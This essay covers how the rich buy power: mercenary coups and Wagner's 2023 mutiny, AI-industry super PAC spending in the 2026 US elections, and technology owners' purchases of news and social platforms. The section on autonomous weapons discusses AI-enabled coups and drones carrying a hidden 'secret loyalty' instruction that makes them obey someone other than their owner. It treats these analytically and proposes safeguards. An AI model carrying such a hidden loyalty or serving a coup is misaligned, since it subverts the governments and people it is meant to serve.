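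In 2004, a small private force looked as if it might be enough to overthrow the government of Equatorial Guinea. The country had few people, a lot of oil and an unpopular president, Teodoro Obiang, who had ruled since 1979. Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, planned to fly in about 70 men, remove Obiang and install an exiled opposition politician, Severo Moto. Private backers put up money, apparently a few million dollars, and presumably hoped for a share of the oil wealth.

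The men never arrived, because on 7 March police in Zimbabwe seized their plane at Harare, where Mann was collecting weapons he had bought from the state arms company. Police in Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party soon afterwards. South African intelligence had learned of the plot and warned both governments. Mann spent more than five years in prison. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty to breaking South Africa's law on mercenary activity by helping to pay for a helicopter, and paid a fine of three million rand.

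The plot failed before the 70 men could try to take the capital, so it is unknown whether they could have succeeded. It failed because the backers needed recruits, a plane and an arms dealer, and anyone involved could reveal the plot.

### The army's caterer

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a restaurant owner from St Petersburg, seemed to have solved these problems. By 2023 his Wagner Group had fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, and he said it had 25,000 men. He had grown rich from state catering contracts, and his company Concord fed the Russian army.

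Wagner began in 2014 as a unit under Dmitry Utkin, a retired military intelligence officer. According to research by the Carnegie Endowment, his men fought in eastern Ukraine under the control of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *Why the Wagner Group Cannot Be Easily Absorbed by the Russian Military* (Marten, 2023) reports that from 2015 they trained next to a GRU special forces brigade, and that some of their passports came from the office that issued them to GRU officers. New America's *Paramilitary Paper Trails* found state medals and false identities in Wagner's personnel data.

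After the mutiny, President Vladimir Putin announced that the state had given Wagner 86.3 billion roubles for wages and bonuses from May 2022 to May 2023, according to MEMRI's *All Of The Funding The Wagner Group Received Came From The State* (2023). Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* reports another 110.2 billion roubles for insurance. Concord received a further 80 billion roubles, about $916 million, for feeding the army. The three sums add up to a little over $3 billion.

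Putin had an obvious reason to belittle Prigozhin that week, and outsiders cannot check the figures. If they are roughly right, Prigozhin could not have replaced the state as Wagner's paymaster. Wages, bonuses and insurance came to 196 billion roubles, nearly two and a half times what Concord received for its army catering, and Concord had to buy the food out of those receipts.

Prigozhin did have his own money. Marten describes hundreds of businesses connected with Wagner, including gold and timber in the Central African Republic and the guarding of oil and gas facilities in Syria. This income could pay for guards and trainers abroad, but hardly for an army at the front in Ukraine. There he depended on the defence ministry for shells, and he complained for months that it was sending too few. Many of his soldiers in Ukraine were convicts the state had released from prison to fight for him.

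Wagner existed only because Putin allowed it. Private military companies are illegal in Russia, so he could have closed it whenever he chose. He tolerated it because it extended Russian influence cheaply, and the public cared less about dead mercenaries than about dead conscripts. When Wagner fighters attacked American special forces in Syria in 2018 and suffered hundreds of casualties, Russian commanders there denied that the men were theirs and refused to help. Wagner was private mainly in form. This arrangement was useful to the Kremlin, but it also put Prigozhin, who had a grievance, in direct command of thousands of soldiers.

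### Twenty-two hours in June 2023

On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered every volunteer formation to sign contracts with it by 1 July. This would have taken Wagner's men in Ukraine away from Prigozhin. He refused, and three days later Putin publicly backed the ministry. The main events that followed, in Moscow time, come from Pir-Budagyan (2023), in *Prigozhin’s Mutiny by the Hour*:

- **23 June, 9:25 p.m.** Prigozhin announces that Wagner's commanders will punish those responsible for Russian deaths and destroy anyone who resists.
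- **24 June, 2:03 a.m.** He announces that his men have crossed from Ukraine into Russia. Ten minutes later the ministry releases a video in which General Sergei Surovikin, who had been friendly to Wagner, urges them to stop.
- **5:15 a.m.** Footage shows fighters around the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia was helping to run the war.
- **10:00 a.m.** Putin calls the march an armed mutiny and promises to punish those behind it.
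- **2:36 p.m.** A Russian news outlet places the column about 360 km south of Moscow.
- **7:25 p.m.** Prigozhin announces that his men are turning back.

Wagner's fighters came within 200 km of Moscow, and some may have come closer. On the way they shot down a command plane and six helicopters, killing between 13 and 20 crew members, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Every man for himself* (2024).

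Wagner's forces retreated, though the army had not defeated them. William Burns, then head of the CIA, thought Russia's security services and military seemed "adrift" for most of the crisis. The best-known explanation for the retreat comes from Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, who negotiated with Prigozhin by phone. By his account, Prigozhin wanted Putin to meet him and to dismiss the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. Lukashenko told him he would get neither, and Prigozhin eventually accepted exile in Belarus. Anonymous British security sources told reporters that Russian agents had also threatened the families of Wagner's leaders.

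Lukashenko had good reason to exaggerate his part, and nobody has confirmed the threats. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone joined the march, though Prigozhin had claimed on the way that half the army was ready to. He may have started too early, since Western officials believed he had planned to capture Shoigu and Gerasimov on a visit to the south, and that the security service discovered the plan two days beforehand. Without those hostages or any defecting units, he might have reached Moscow, but he would have had to fight for it with no fresh supply of shells.

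### What became of the force

The state dropped the charges against Prigozhin, and Wagner prepared to hand its heavy weapons to the army. Two months after the mutiny, his plane crashed, killing him and Wagner's top commanders. Many people believe Putin ordered the killing. Shoigu remained defence minister until May 2024, when Putin moved him to another senior post.

In a 2024 memo for PONARS Eurasia, Marten recounts that about 8,000 fighters had gone to Belarus, but most probably left once it became clear that Lukashenko would not pay them. The Kremlin split responsibility for the rest among the National Guard, a Chechen unit within it, and the GRU, which supervises a new Africa Corps. Marten compares this to Putin's usual practice of giving rival agencies overlapping jobs to prevent coups.

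The Wagner name has survived in the Central African Republic. The group's men there will keep their security and business contracts under an agreement with the Africa Corps, according to Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (2026). Their operation earns money for Russia and does not threaten anyone in Moscow.

### Why private armies rarely keep their owners in power

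Soldiers can harm a paymaster in ways that a newspaper editor or a legislator cannot. They can run away, as some of the Pinkertons wanted to, or leave when the pay stops. They can use a crisis to demand more, as Sforza did with Pavia, and they can take the paymaster's place. Better pay helps prevent desertion, but a stronger force is also more dangerous to the person paying for it.

The other difficulty is that private armed forces depend on the state. Carnegie's company had the law on its side, so the militia came to its aid. Prigozhin kept his army for nine years because Putin found it useful, and lost it soon after he turned it against Putin's generals.

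The British East India Company went much further than any of them. By the nineteenth century it had its own army, governed territory and collected taxes (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). It had conquered much of India while the Mughal empire was breaking up and London was months away by sea. But in 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year the British government took over its army and territory.

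### Weapons that do not need to be paid

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, could remove some of these dangers because they don't desert, demand bonuses or report plots to the police. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI-controlled weapons able to replace soldiers could obey a single person. It adds that a plotter might need only a fraction of a country's forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. The mutiny in Russia partly supports this. A small force took a major headquarters in one night, but it still needed other units to join it or keep doing nothing.

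The report is about machines far more capable than those in use when it appeared. The fighting in Mali suggests that armed drones have not yet replaced infantry. The Africa Corps brought in a new type of suicide drone there in 2026 and increased its air strikes after losing ground to insurgents in April, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Africa Corps Deploys New Drone in Mali as Strikes Increase* (2026). Russia has nevertheless lost more than a tenth of its forces in the country, according to an investigator's estimate in allAfrica's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says* (2026). A private owner of armed drones would also need explosives, spare parts, launch sites and technicians, and a government could cut off most of these or arrest the people who provide them.

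Privately funded companies such as Anduril in the United States and Helsing in Germany now make armed drones. This does not give their owners private armies, because the companies make the weapons for governments. Control of the drones' software is a more realistic source of power. A company that can update a drone after delivery may also be able to disable it or hide an instruction that makes it obey someone else. Forethought calls such an instruction a "secret loyalty". Whoever controls the updates could then turn the drones against their owner, whether a government or a billionaire, as Sforza turned his army against Milan.

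American law is fairly strict about private possession of weapons. Federal law requires owners to register bombs and missiles, and a 2018 act bans flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation regulator allows it. All fifty states have some law against unauthorised private military units. Arms makers must register with the State Department and need a licence to export. But they may legally build and test weapons that nobody else can own, and apart from competition law, little prevents one American from owning an entire drone company.

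The rules on command are weaker. A federal procurement rule, *Services of quasi-military armed forces*, still keeps the government from hiring the kind of company the Anti-Pinkerton Act was meant to exclude, but it covers companies that rent out armed forces and does not mention companies that sell armed machines. A 2023 Defense Department directive required autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department can change this policy without Congress, and the directive does not settle what a weapon should do if the president's orders conflict with the law. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Singh and Reuel suggest that states could protect their monopoly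 on force by limiting private companies' development and export of autonomous weapons. Either measure would need a government willing to enforce it. Russia bans private military companies, but the ban did not stop Wagner while Putin wanted it.

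## AI companies' money in the 2026 US elections and the limits of campaign spending

Rich Americans can seek a friendlier government without using force, because the law lets them spend as much as they like on elections. In 2026, two rival networks of AI industry donors spent money on elections, one seeking lighter regulation and the other stricter. Most of the candidates they backed won, but neither network seems to have gained much that it would not have had anyway.

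### Why the spending has no limit

American law treats giving money to a candidate differently from spending money independently to help that candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions because a large gift might be a disguised bribe. It struck down limits on independent spending and on candidates' spending of their own money, reasoning that both are political speech. In 2010, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations may also pay for campaign advertisements if they act independently of the candidate.

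Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, an appeals court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt anyone, Congress has no good reason to limit contributions to groups that do nothing else. These groups are called super PACs. In 2026 a donor could give a congressional candidate at most $3,500 per election but could give a super PAC $25 million or more. Companies may also give to super PACs, although the Tillman Act still bans them from giving to federal candidates.

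Later rulings loosened the rules further. *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) removed the cap on one person's total donations to candidates and parties. *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022) let campaigns use post-election donations to repay more of what their candidates had lent them, which makes it less risky for a rich candidate to pay for a race. *NRSC v. FEC*, which the Court heard in December 2025, concerned how much parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, so super PACs' right to unlimited spending did not depend on it.

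All this assumes that super PACs are independent of candidates. But in 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the rules, allowed them to plan door-to-door canvassing with a campaign. Donors can also stay anonymous by giving to a nonprofit that passes the money on. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants *Citizens United* overturned, argues that unlimited spending lets donors decide who can run for office and what the winners do once elected. Defenders of the ruling reply that an advertisement works only if it persuades voters, who remain free to ignore it.

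### The crypto industry's model

The AI networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors built for the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large sum, supported friendly candidates in both parties and heavily attacked a few opponents, usually with advertisements that did not mention crypto. It spent about $40 million in Ohio against Senator Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he lost.

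CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts Fairshake's spending at $200 million and credits it with the 2025 law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) and the progress of a broader bill that the industry wanted. Fairshake probably deserves only part of the credit, because Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years and Donald Trump had promised to help the industry before he won the presidency. But a nervous legislator could not be sure that Brown would have lost without the $40 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, quotes an earlier boast by Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

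### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. It shares a strategist with Fairshake. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $80.8 million in disclosed donations, of which $75 million came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The network claims to have raised over $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference may be money held by its nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not name its donors.

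Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. It wants stronger safeguards and is more supportive of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, which KERA News (2026) describes as opposing federal efforts to freeze state rules "without adequate federal safeguards". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections. The condition limits election spending less than it might seem, because a group with $20 million for public education can use more of its other donations for politics.

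Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, the super PAC passed $3.3 million to the network's arm for Democrats that quarter, while the network's nonprofit, which need not name its donors, sent the same arm nearly $10 million. Voters could therefore trace only about a quarter of that money to named people. Leading the Future's money was also hard to trace, because it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke the disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

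Both networks' policies could also enrich their donors. Lighter rules would lower costs for the companies Andreessen and Horowitz invest in, and critics quoted by Citation Needed suspect that the rules Anthropic favours would help its own business. The networks are also closer in policy than their attacks on each other suggest. CNBC found that both support some safeguards, including protections for children, and Public First's leader, Brad Carson, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state ones.

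PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* totals the networks' spending on House and Senate races, using filings up to 11 November 2026. It leaves out Building the Future, a committee that Leading the Future's backers created late in the campaign to support data centres, so the table adds Citation Needed's figure for that committee.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big, $19.7 million | Jobs and Democracy, $18.9 million |
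| Arm for Republicans | American Mission, $16.3 million | Defending Our Values, $7.9 million |
| Data-centre committee | Building the Future, $2.5 million | none |
| Total | $38.5 million | $26.8 million |
| Share spent on one New York primary | 21% | 56% |

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Smaller groups presumably account for most of the remaining $14 million. One of these, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed several Republican candidates for the Senate. The Next Web (2026) reported that another, Innovation Council Action, had pledged about $100 million, though it may not all be spent.

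Meta concentrated on state politics, where legislators were writing many of the AI rules that companies disliked. It set up four committees, including one for Republicans in Texas and one for Democrats in Illinois. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unofficial tracker, counted $45 million in one committee and $20 million in another, both dormant. It counted only $1.9 million spent by June 2026. Meta had put aside almost as much as the two networks spent on Congress.

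### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary effectively decides the seat. Leading the Future made him its main target.

Sledge found that the two networks had spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. PaidForPolitics' later figures are slightly higher, at $15.0 million for him from Public First and $8.2 million against him from Leading the Future. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also includes spending by other groups that favour AI safety rules. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support another candidate, Micah Lasher. Outside spending passed $40 million, the most in any House primary that year.

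Lasher won in June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher, the new nominee, held much the same views. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause in building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

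The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin has an obvious reason to argue that the attacks backfired, and Bores also received $15 million in support, so we can't tell whether he rose because of the attacks or the money spent to counter them. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win anyway. At the least, the contest shows that one donor with an AI fortune may have to outspend another, as William Clark found in Montana when Marcus Daly set out to stop him.

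### How to win 90% of your races

Both networks did very well in the primaries overall. CNBC found that by early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for a vote. Public First's candidates had won ten of eleven primaries, and only Bores had lost.

A group can get figures like these without changing any results. Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates, of whom 18 each have a 95% chance of winning and two each have a 50% chance. If its money has no effect, it should still expect 18 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.5 = 18.1 wins, a success rate of about 90%.

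Suppose the super PAC instead gives $100,000 to each of the eighteen and $4 million to each of the two. If both candidates in the close races lose, it can still expect about 17 wins out of 20, or 85%. But $8 million of its $9.8 million, or 82%, will have gone to those two candidates. A fairer test would compare its wins with the number forecasters expected before it spent anything.

In *Election results*, White looked at primaries for 88 seats where AI or crypto groups had spent money. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of their money was spent on the losing side. White calls this strategy "back the winners" and thinks its purpose is partly to buy or reward loyalty. A safe incumbent who receives $500,000 she did not need may still feel grateful, and she will be able to return the favor in Congress.

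### November

The AI networks largely avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

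American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998. In Montana's 1st District, the Republican Aaron Flint conceded after American Mission had spent $590,000 on him.

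Public First lost close races too. In Florida's 25th District, it spent $857,000 on a Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future spent $260,000 on the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Public First also spent $960,000 to help a Republican win his primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. Its successes included Colorado's 8th District, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost, and Nebraska, where it gave modest support to Senator Pete Ricketts, who won.

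Several reports made AI companies' losses look much larger by adding crypto money. White counted AI and crypto groups together after the election and found that they were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after, with $74.7 million spent on losers. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on a single race, Sherrod Brown's attempt to return to the Senate, which he won.

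According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, 44% of all outside money in general-election races called by mid-November backed the winner. The share was 22% for Defend American Jobs, one of Fairshake's committees, 69% for Leading the Future's two main arms, and 77% for Public First's, which spent only $1.1 million in these races. Adding Building the Future's $2.5 million, all of which seems to have gone to Graham, lowers Leading the Future's share to about 50%. The AI networks did better than average mainly because they chose safe seats.

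Their losses don't prove that voters were punishing AI, because Democrats won control of Congress that night and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of who funded them. The main Republican super PACs for the Senate and House spent only 3% and 4% of their money, respectively, on winning candidates. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, which suggests that many disliked the industry's building plans. But Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. Voters may have strong views about a nearby data centre and still choose a senator for other reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

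### How hard it is to change a vote

Political scientists had found the same thing in much more controlled conditions. In a typical field experiment, a campaign randomly chooses which voters to visit, phone or write to. Researchers then survey those voters and a similar group the campaign left alone. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such experiments with nine new ones in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018).

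"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" puts its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate at zero. The average effect was about one extra vote for every 800 people, too small to distinguish from zero. Contact many months before the election sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before anyone voted. Most general-election voters can see each candidate's party on the ballot, and that is usually enough for them to choose.

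Most of these experiments tested canvassing, telephone calls and post, whereas super PACs spend heavily on television. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) tested television advertising with Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas, which let them randomize where and when about $2 million of advertisements ran. Support for Perry rose sharply where the advertisements ran, but most of the gain had disappeared a week later.

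These findings don't show that a candidate could safely spend nothing, because the experiments measure what extra contact adds when voters are already hearing from both sides. A tiny effect can also decide a very close race, since one vote in 800 comes to 375 votes among 300,000 people, but a donor can seldom know in advance which races will be that close.

### Billionaires on the ballot

Michael Bloomberg made perhaps the most expensive attempt to buy voters' support. He entered the Democratic presidential race in November 2019 and spent more than $1 billion of his own money in just over three months. His advertising made him a contender, raising him from a few percent in national polls to about 15%. Then he performed badly in his first debate. On Super Tuesday, when 14 states voted, he won only the territory of American Samoa, and he withdrew the next day.

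Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, spent about $340 million in the same contest and won no delegates. In November 2026 the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost the election for governor of Ohio despite spending millions of his own money. Most of the billionaire candidates whom Krcmaric and colleagues studied won, but they could choose their races, as the AI networks could.

In April 2025 Wisconsin held an election that would decide whether liberals or conservatives had a majority on its supreme court. Elon Musk, who had helped fund Trump's winning campaign the previous autumn,
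 spent more than $20 million, together with groups he funded, supporting the conservative, Brad Schimel. At a rally, Musk handed two voters cheques for $1 million each. The liberal, Susan Crawford, also had billionaire donors, and her side made Musk a central issue. Total spending reached about $100 million, a record for an American court election.

Crawford won by ten percentage points. Many people concluded that Musk had driven voters away, which is possible, but a liberal had won the previous contest for the court, in 2023, by eleven points without his involvement. The similar margins suggest that his money and the backlash against it either cancelled out or mattered little. America PAC, the super PAC Musk founded in 2024, did even worse in November 2026. PaidForPolitics found that of the $86.7 million it spent on general-election races that have been called, less than 1% backed winners.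 The $86.7 million is more than all the AI super PACs spent, and counts of AI money generally leave it out.

### Where money does make a difference

Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and on ballot measures. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't rely on the party label, and many voters have never heard of any of the candidates. Most of what they learn may then come from a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising.

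The AI networks backed winning candidates in Republican primaries for safe seats. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas, which called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He won the nomination. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's candidates won three such primaries on one night in March, with at least $500,000 spent in support of each. Because the seats were safe, the winners could expect to enter Congress however their party did nationally.

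Even in primaries, money often failed. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries lost often in the 2026 Illinois primaries. Leading the Future spent $1.4 million there on Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, and he lost. An open race with many candidates may be more promising for a rich newcomer. Steyer entered such a race in 2026 when he ran for governor of California, again with his own money. Candidates from all parties share one primary ballot there and the top two advance to the November election, so about a fifth of the vote can be enough to advance.

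Campaign spending also has more effect in contests that few people follow. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising had larger effects in elections below the presidential level than in presidential ones. State legislative races may attract very little television advertising, which could make Meta's plan cheaper and more effective than spending on Senate races. The Texas Tribune reported that a committee backed by Meta had spent $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas.

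A donor can gain access to officials without changing any election. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that was asking 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone due to attend had donated to campaigns, but the group told only some offices, chosen at random, and described the attendees to the rest as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told the attendees were donors.

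The donors in that experiment were ordinary people, so someone who has given $25 million can presumably meet almost anyone. But the researchers measured who got a meeting, not whether the meeting changed a vote. AI executives and companies also gave millions to Trump's inauguration, and Campaign Legal Center argues that they received clear "returns" in policy. That may be true, but the administration already favoured light regulation. The AI networks' election money most clearly bought access, the lowest of the four degrees of power.

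### Why is there so little money in politics?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that people who benefit from government favours seem to pay very little for them. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, gives figures for this puzzle, known as the Tullock paradox. Candidates, parties and other groups raised almost $3 billion for the 2000 federal elections. Defence companies gave about $10.6 million, less than 0.01% of the roughly $134 billion the government spent on goods and services from the defence industry that year.

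If such small gifts secured such large contracts, companies would have had reason to give far more. The law capped their contributions at the time, but most corporate committees gave much less than the cap. Low spending is harder to explain now that super PACs can spend without limit. Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, so a policy that raised its value by a tenth of one percent would be worth $1.27 billion to its shareholders, 16 times what all AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections.

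Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributions buy little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions affect how members of Congress vote. In about three-quarters of the tests, the effect was statistically insignificant or went in the wrong direction. Individuals gave most of the money, and they seemed to give much as people give to charity, because they cared about a cause and could afford it. This account fits the weak results of campaign advertising, but it explains less well why companies with no political cause keep giving. A study of recorded votes would also miss a clause that a legislator quietly removed from a bill in committee.

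Another possibility is that favours are valuable but cheap, because many politicians can supply them. A company that needs one more vote can approach dozens of legislators, and each knows that someone else may accept less. Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) how far this could push the price down. Suppose a lobbyist promises each of five committee members a large reward for a yes vote that decides the result, and a trivial one for any other yes vote. A member who expects the others to vote yes cannot change the outcome, so she votes yes for the trivial reward. All five vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the lobbyist pays only the trivial rewards. This works only if the lobbyist can see how each member votes and the members trust an arrangement that may be illegal. It also gets harder if an opponent makes offers too, as Public First could.

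Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argued in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) that much of interest groups' influence comes from the threat of spending. A group might give a legislator $5,000 and let her know that it would spend $1 million on her opponent if she voted against it. If she complies, the public record contains only the $5,000, although she acted because of the threatened $1 million. The theory predicts that groups seeking narrow favours will give to only one side in a race, and mostly to candidates who are going to win easily. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in House elections from 1984 to 1990.

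The AI networks' preference for safe seats matches this prediction. White, who runs Citation Needed, made a similar point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), before the New York primary. She said that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law and that the groups were mainly sending a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that both networks were sending such messages, with Leading the Future warning politicians not to regulate AI without the industry and Public First promising to support those who did.

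But groups seeking access would also back safe incumbents, so the pattern fits both explanations. The threat theory is also hard to disprove, because a threat that works leaves almost no evidence. Better evidence would be legislators changing their position on AI after the attacks on Bores, in districts where neither network had spent anything. Nobody appears to have looked for that systematically.

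A threat to spend against politicians also has to be believable. The donors to Leading the Future could easily replace everything it spent in 2026. But politicians have less reason to fear an industry's super PAC than they did after 2024, because they have seen Brown win back a Senate seat despite more than $64 million in opposing spending.

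## Buying news outlets and social platforms

The effect of a campaign advertisement tends to fade within days, but the owner of a channel can choose its editors and shape what viewers see every night. People with technology fortunes have recently bought that kind of power in the United States. Elon Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter in 2022. In 2025 and 2026, the family of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle, took over CBS and CNN and gained a stake in TikTok.

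### What silence cost in Peru

Some of the best evidence of what news outlets are worth to someone seeking political control comes from bribes. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept signed receipts and filmed himself handing over cash. *How to Subvert Democracy* (John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid different people.

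Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori, paid many of the legislators he bribed $10,000 to $20,000 a month, and usually paid judges somewhat less. He paid the owners of Channel 4, the most popular television station, $1.5 million a month. McMillan and Zoido calculate that a typical television owner cost about a hundred times as much as a typical politician, and that one channel cost five times as much as all the bribed opposition politicians together.

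The main reason is that Montesinos could choose among legislators but needed nearly every channel. Fujimori's party won 52 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, nine short of a majority. If one opposition member asked too much, Montesinos could try any of nearly seventy others. But a single popular channel could make a scandal public. If he paid four channels to keep quiet and a fifth reported the story, he had wasted his money. Each owner could therefore demand a large part of what the regime's survival was worth. Montesinos worried much less about newspapers, because few Peruvians read them.

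The prices Montesinos paid are an imperfect measure of power. Station owners were already rich and would hardly have noticed $15,000 a month, and they risked losing advertisers and viewers. Montesinos was also spending public money, so he had little reason to bargain hard. But these factors can't easily explain a hundredfold difference.

### Musk and Twitter

Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022, tried to withdraw that summer, and completed the purchase in October after the company sued him. He sold more than $20 billion of Tesla shares that year, and other investors contributed, including Larry Ellison with $1 billion. Banks lent about $13 billion, which Twitter itself had to repay. The purchase came before the AI boom, so it is an example of buying a platform with a technology fortune rather than with AI wealth in particular.

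Musk took Twitter off the stock market, which left no public shareholders to object to his decisions. He fired the top executives on the first day and about half the staff soon afterwards. He restored Donald Trump's account after an online poll, along with many others that the old management had suspended. He let anyone buy the blue badge that had confirmed prominent users' identities, and buyers' replies ranked higher. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew more views than Musk's.

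Musk needed almost no government approval to buy and run Twitter. The American antitrust agencies let their waiting period expire without objecting, and a social platform needs no broadcasting licence. Governments could still punish the platform, which he renamed X, for how it operated. Brazil's supreme court blocked it for more than five weeks in 2024, until it obeyed orders to suspend accounts and paid its fines. The European Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly because its paid badges misled users.

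X did badly as a business at first. Musk said in July 2023 that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. His AI company, xAI, took X over in March 2025 at a valuation of $45 billion including debt. That was roughly what he had paid, but he controlled both companies and could largely set the price. SpaceX has owned X since merging with xAI.

### What the feed does to its users

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested whether X's ranking of posts changes people's politics. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to one of two feeds for seven weeks. One showed posts that X's algorithm selected, and the other showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first.

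Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party identification did not measurably change. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and it led users to follow conservative activists. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following those activists, which may be why their opinions did not move back.

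These are large effects for seven weeks, but the experiment does not show that Musk caused them. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues had already found, using data from 2020, that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries. The algorithm might favour whatever keeps people reading, and angry conservative posts may do that well. Still, the experiment shows that the way posts are ranked can change opinions, and Musk can alter the ranking without telling anyone.

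### The Ellisons' money

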